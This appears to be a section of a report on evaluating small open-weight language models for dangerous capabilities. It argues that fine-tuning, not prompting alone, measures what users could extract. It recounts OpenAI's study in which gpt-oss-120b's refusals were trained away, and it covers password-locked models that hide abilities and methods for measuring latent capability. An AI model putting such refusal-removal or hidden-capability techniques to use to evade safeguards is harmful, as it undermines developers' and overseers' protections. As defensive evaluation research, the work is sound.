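An evaluator should find the best score that prompting can reach and then fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. A score from prompting alone is usually a lower bound on what users could get from the model. How far they could exceed it depends on their effort, so evaluators should report how much effort each score took.

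### Why open weights change the question

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block fine-tuning, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

A model that refuses dangerous requests scores zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if it could answer the questions. This happened to gpt-oss-120b on one biology test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then trained the model to comply. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and this could be done without reducing the model's general abilities.

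Let R(c) be the highest score that someone could reach by improving the model with a budget of c. R never falls as c rises, because a larger budget still allows every method that a smaller one does. A prompt-only score estimates R(c) for a very small c, and the elicitation gap at a given budget is R(c) minus the recorded score. The recorded score can also be too high, for instance if the model has memorized the test or the evaluator has picked the luckiest of many prompts.

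The right value of c depends on who might misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes malicious users who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. An evaluator needs separate estimates for a novice with a laptop and a well-funded team.

Simple prompts often fail to bring out everything a model can do, according to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning was more reliable than prompting on coding tasks.

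### Sorting the failures

An evaluator cannot try every possible improvement, so a practical approach is to make the obvious ones, sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them, and then test the model on tasks that were not used to develop the improvements.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on almost any task | The model refuses, or answers in a format the scoring program can't read | Fix it, even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success |
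| Trade-off: a simple fix helps here but may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it on practice tasks, or treat it as spurious |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then accept the failures that remain |

An easily fixed failure counts as a success because the aim is to estimate what a determined user would achieve after fixing it. These categories come from evaluators' experience, not controlled experiments.

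They are also harder to apply to small models. If a large model gives its answer in the wrong format, the failure is almost certainly spurious. But a small model may make the same mistake because it can't keep track of the instructions, which could hold it back on any complicated task. Fine-tuning on about ten examples can help distinguish the two cases. If the format errors disappear and the score on longer tasks also rises, the failure was probably spurious.

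Newer guidance adds rules for keeping the final test separate. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from an international network of government AI institutes and builds on a draft by the US standards agency NIST. It recommends dividing a test's questions into three sets:

- Two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves.
- 70% to 80% of the questions for choosing prompts and settings.
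- 20% to 30% for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at until everything else is fixed.

A final set with 25% of 500 questions has only 125, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. NAAIMES adds that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. Its guidance covers prompts, settings and scoring but not fine-tuning, so an evaluator of an open-weight model has to add that step.

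In its protocol, the AI Security Institute asks researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of training and report methods that failed. Reporting failed methods is particularly useful for small models, since a prompt that helps one model often harms another.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI produced the most thorough public example of testing by fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They then compared it with three open models from other companies and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level.

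In biology, the training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests and roughly matched it on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. On most of the biology tests, another open model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the training made no clear difference, and the model still scored below o3.

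Wallace and colleagues list several reasons a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not fine-tune the other companies' models, so the comparison understates what those models could do and probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds.

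Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also miss risk that builds up gradually. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, models can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also judging the absolute level of risk.

The study gives little direct evidence about small models, since gpt-oss-120b is more than ten times the size of the largest models that count as small in this report. But Wallace and colleagues think even small open models may reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace. Their method would also cost far less to run on a small model.

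### Is there much left to find in a well-trained model?

The cybersecurity result supports an argument against extensive elicitation. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks. The original model never refused these tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Training on worked solutions and choosing the best of several actions each added no more than four points.

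An earlier experiment with agents built on GPT-4 gave a similar result. OpenAI's post-training raised the agents' success rate on a mixed set of tasks from 5% to 30%. Better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among possible actions then added only 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If the developer has already brought out most of a model's ability, an outside evaluator may find little more.

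This argument is stronger for general skills, which developers have good reason to train, than for narrow tasks. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had already been through its developer's full training, but fine-tuning still greatly improved it on Preply's grammar task. So a small model that scores well on general tests may still have a lot to gain on a specialized task.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

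When fine-tuning raises a score, the training may have taught the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. The difference affects how easily other people could get the same result. A few examples and a cheap computer may be enough to bring out an existing ability, but to teach a new one, someone has to find or write good training data, which may take expertise that most people don't have.

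Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, so a model's starting score can't show whether it has the ability. The amount of training it needs to do the task well is more informative.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured elicitation by limiting how many of a model's parameters training could change. It found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%.

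In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) instead froze the weights, fixed a set of random directions in which the weights could move, and trained a short list of numbers that set how far to move in each direction. All the layers can share one list, so the list can be as short as a single number. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning and averaged their scores over six mathematics tests. In the first column below, the smaller number applies to the 7-billion-parameter model.

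| Numbers trained | 3B: score (%) | 3B: share of full gain | 7B: score (%) | 7B: share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | 40.3 | – |
| 13 or 16 | 37.1 | 29% | 50.1 | 66% |
| 49 or 63 | 39.9 | 47% | 49.6 | 62% |
| 196 or 252 | 45.0 | 80% | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 or 504 | 46.1 | 88% | 54.4 | 95% |
| All | 48.0 | 100% | 55.2 | 100% |

Thirteen numbers at two bytes each take up 26 bytes, about the same as the 24 bytes in the sentence "Let's think step by step". Neither is long enough to contain a method for solving competition problems, so most of what the trained model uses must already be in its weights. Morris and colleagues suggest the training mainly changes the style of the answers, for example by making them longer.

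The starting scores weaken this evidence somewhat. Morris and colleagues report that, before the added training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 76% on GSM8K word problems in one experiment and 88.2% in another. Training 13 parameters raised the score to about 91% both times, so the gain was either 15 points or 4. Part of the larger gain may simply make up for a poor prompt. Qwen models also responded to much smaller changes than Llama models did, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

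### Why small models can fail this test

A large gain from a tiny change is good evidence that a model already had the ability. If the model doesn't improve, that is only weak evidence that it lacked the ability, because the size of the change needed depends on the training method as well as on what the model knows. Morris and colleagues found that training on worked solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same score.

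The effect of fine-tuning also depends on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance of Qwen2.5 32B, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. One interpretation is that only the larger model already had most of the ability. But Li and colleagues found that small models learn poorly from long solutions, so training with short solutions or rewards might have given a different result.

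In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with LoRA and reinforcement learning, using one graphics card for less than 24 hours. Rank-8 LoRA consistently failed, while rank 256 worked on standard instruction-tuned models. An evaluator who saved compute by trying only rank 8 would have concluded that these models could not improve.

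### Counting the information in bits

Donoway and colleagues offer a more exact way to separate eliciting from teaching, which they call excess description length (EDL). It measures how much useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example, L is the finished model's average error on new examples, and the sum runs over all training examples. If the logarithms are base 2, the result is in bits.

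In an invented example, three models start at or below chance on four-option questions. A model that gives each option equal probability has an error of 2 bits per question.

| Model | What happens in training | EDL (bits) | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Error stays at 2 for 5 examples, then drops to 0.5 | 7.5 | Mostly right |
| B | Error falls steadily from 2 to 0.5 over 2,000 examples | 1,500 | Mostly right |
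| C | Error is 6 for 3 examples, because the model doesn't answer with a letter, then stays at 2 | 12 | Chance |

A and B end up equally good, but B had to take in 200 times as much information, so training probably taught B the skill and only brought it out in A. C learned only the answer format. Its error dropped quickly, and an evaluator who did not also check its accuracy could mistake that drop for a sign of hidden ability.

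*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models from several families and in several sizes. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level of performance, and sometimes a single example was enough to elicit it. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model had already learned about the task.

EDL depends on the training method, though, so a badly chosen learning rate could make a hidden ability look like a missing one. For an open model, even a low estimate of hidden ability is only partly reassuring, because a user with enough data can teach the model the ability. EDL helps estimate how difficult that teaching would be.

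### A procedure for a 4-billion-parameter model

Suppose an evaluator has 1,500 short-answer questions that stand in for a dangerous skill. The evaluator sets aside 300 for the final scores and uses the rest for exploring, choosing prompts and training.

1. **Check the template and the scoring.** The evaluator runs a few questions, reads every output, and counts refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. The model's score on a public test should also be close to the one its developer published. NAAIMES warns that faulty chat templates, compressed weights and software bugs can all weaken a model without any visible sign.
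2. **Try several short prompts.** These should include the bare question, a request for step-by-step work, a few worked examples and a plan written by a stronger model. The evaluator can also repeat the most important instruction at the end.
3. **Use an easier answer form.** The model chooses among listed answers, which removes some of the task demands that hide small models' abilities. The evaluator can also take several answers per question and check whether any is right.
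4. **Fine-tune on growing amounts of data.** Amounts of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples show how quickly the score rises. A further run with the answers shuffled among the questions teaches the format but not the skill, so it shows how much of the gain comes from format alone.
5. **Report every score with its cost.** The cost is what another person would have to spend to get the same result, including the training data.

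The evaluator makes all choices on the questions used for tuning and only then runs each version on the 300 final questions. Invented results might look like this, with labels at $2 each:

| Version | Score (%) | Cost to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, wrong chat template | 6 | Nothing |
| Bare question, template and scoring corrected | 14 | 1 hour of work |
| Best of eight short prompts | 19 | 3 hours |
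| Best prompt, choosing among four answers | 52 | 3 hours, and a list of possible answers |
| Best prompt, right at least once in 16 attempts | 37 | 3 hours, and a way to check answers |
| Tuned on 10 examples | 25 | $20 |
| Tuned on 100 examples, answers shuffled | 20 | $200 |
| Tuned on 100 examples | 38 | $200 |
| Tuned on 1,000 examples | 42 | $2,000 |

Corrected for guessing, the 52% becomes (52 − 25)/75, or 36%, which is close to the 37% from repeated attempts and the 38% from 100 training examples. The similar results from three different methods suggest that the model already had an ability that the best prompt drew out only about half the time.

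The fine-tuning results support this. The score doubles with the first 100 examples, and the next 900 add 4 points, which is within sampling error. If the score had been 20% after 100 examples and 42% after 1,000, teaching would have been the more likely explanation. In that case, needing a thousand expert answers might stop some attackers.

A headline figure of 19% would be misleading for this model. "38% for about $200" is a better summary, as long as the report also gives the other rows. A full day of reinforcement learning, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, would add only $12 at the rental price of $0.50 an hour assumed earlier. NAAIMES leaves open which tests evaluators with little money should prioritize. For a small open model, a LoRA run on 100 examples is a strong candidate.

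Costs in dollars go out of date and are hard to compare across methods. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If the tuned model matched an untuned model from the same family trained with six times the compute, the gain would be 6. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Estimating the gain for a small model requires scores from several models in its family.

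### Risks that seem to appear suddenly

Evaluators often test models of several sizes to see at what size a risk first appears. If they use only prompts, the risk can seem to appear suddenly at a large size even though the underlying ability has grown steadily.

Suppose a model has the skill to solve a share a of the problems, and understands the prompt and gives a readable answer a share u of the time. If the two are independent, its score with a prompt is

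S = a × u.

In this invented example, fine-tuning raises u to 1 and leaves a unchanged:

| Parameters | a (%) | u | Score with a prompt (%) | Score after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| 4B | 35 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 12B | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 50 |
| 30B | 65 | 0.9 | 58.5 | 65 |

Skill rises by 15 points at each step, but the prompted score rises by less than 3 points at the first step and by more than 43 at the last. If 30% were the level of concern, models would reach it between 12 and 30 billion parameters when prompted, but between 1 and 4 billion when fine-tuned. A rule that exempted models below 12 billion parameters would then miss the 4-billion-parameter model.

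Real models show parts of this pattern. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues that led to the emergence law, fine-tuned models rose above chance earlier in pretraining than prompted ones did. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a smooth S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to the scores that models can reach after further training. Base models' scores were less regular, and some models with more compute scored lower than others with less. These were general benchmarks, so they don't show how dangerous skills change with size.

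Too little fine-tuning can also create a false jump. The 29 worked solutions that helped a 32-billion-parameter model did almost nothing for a 7-billion-parameter one, so a graph of those results would show an ability appearing somewhere between the two sizes. Evaluators can check for this by testing every model size with several amounts of fine-tuning. If the jump moves to a smaller size as fine-tuning increases, it reflects the limits of the test more than the size at which the risk begins.
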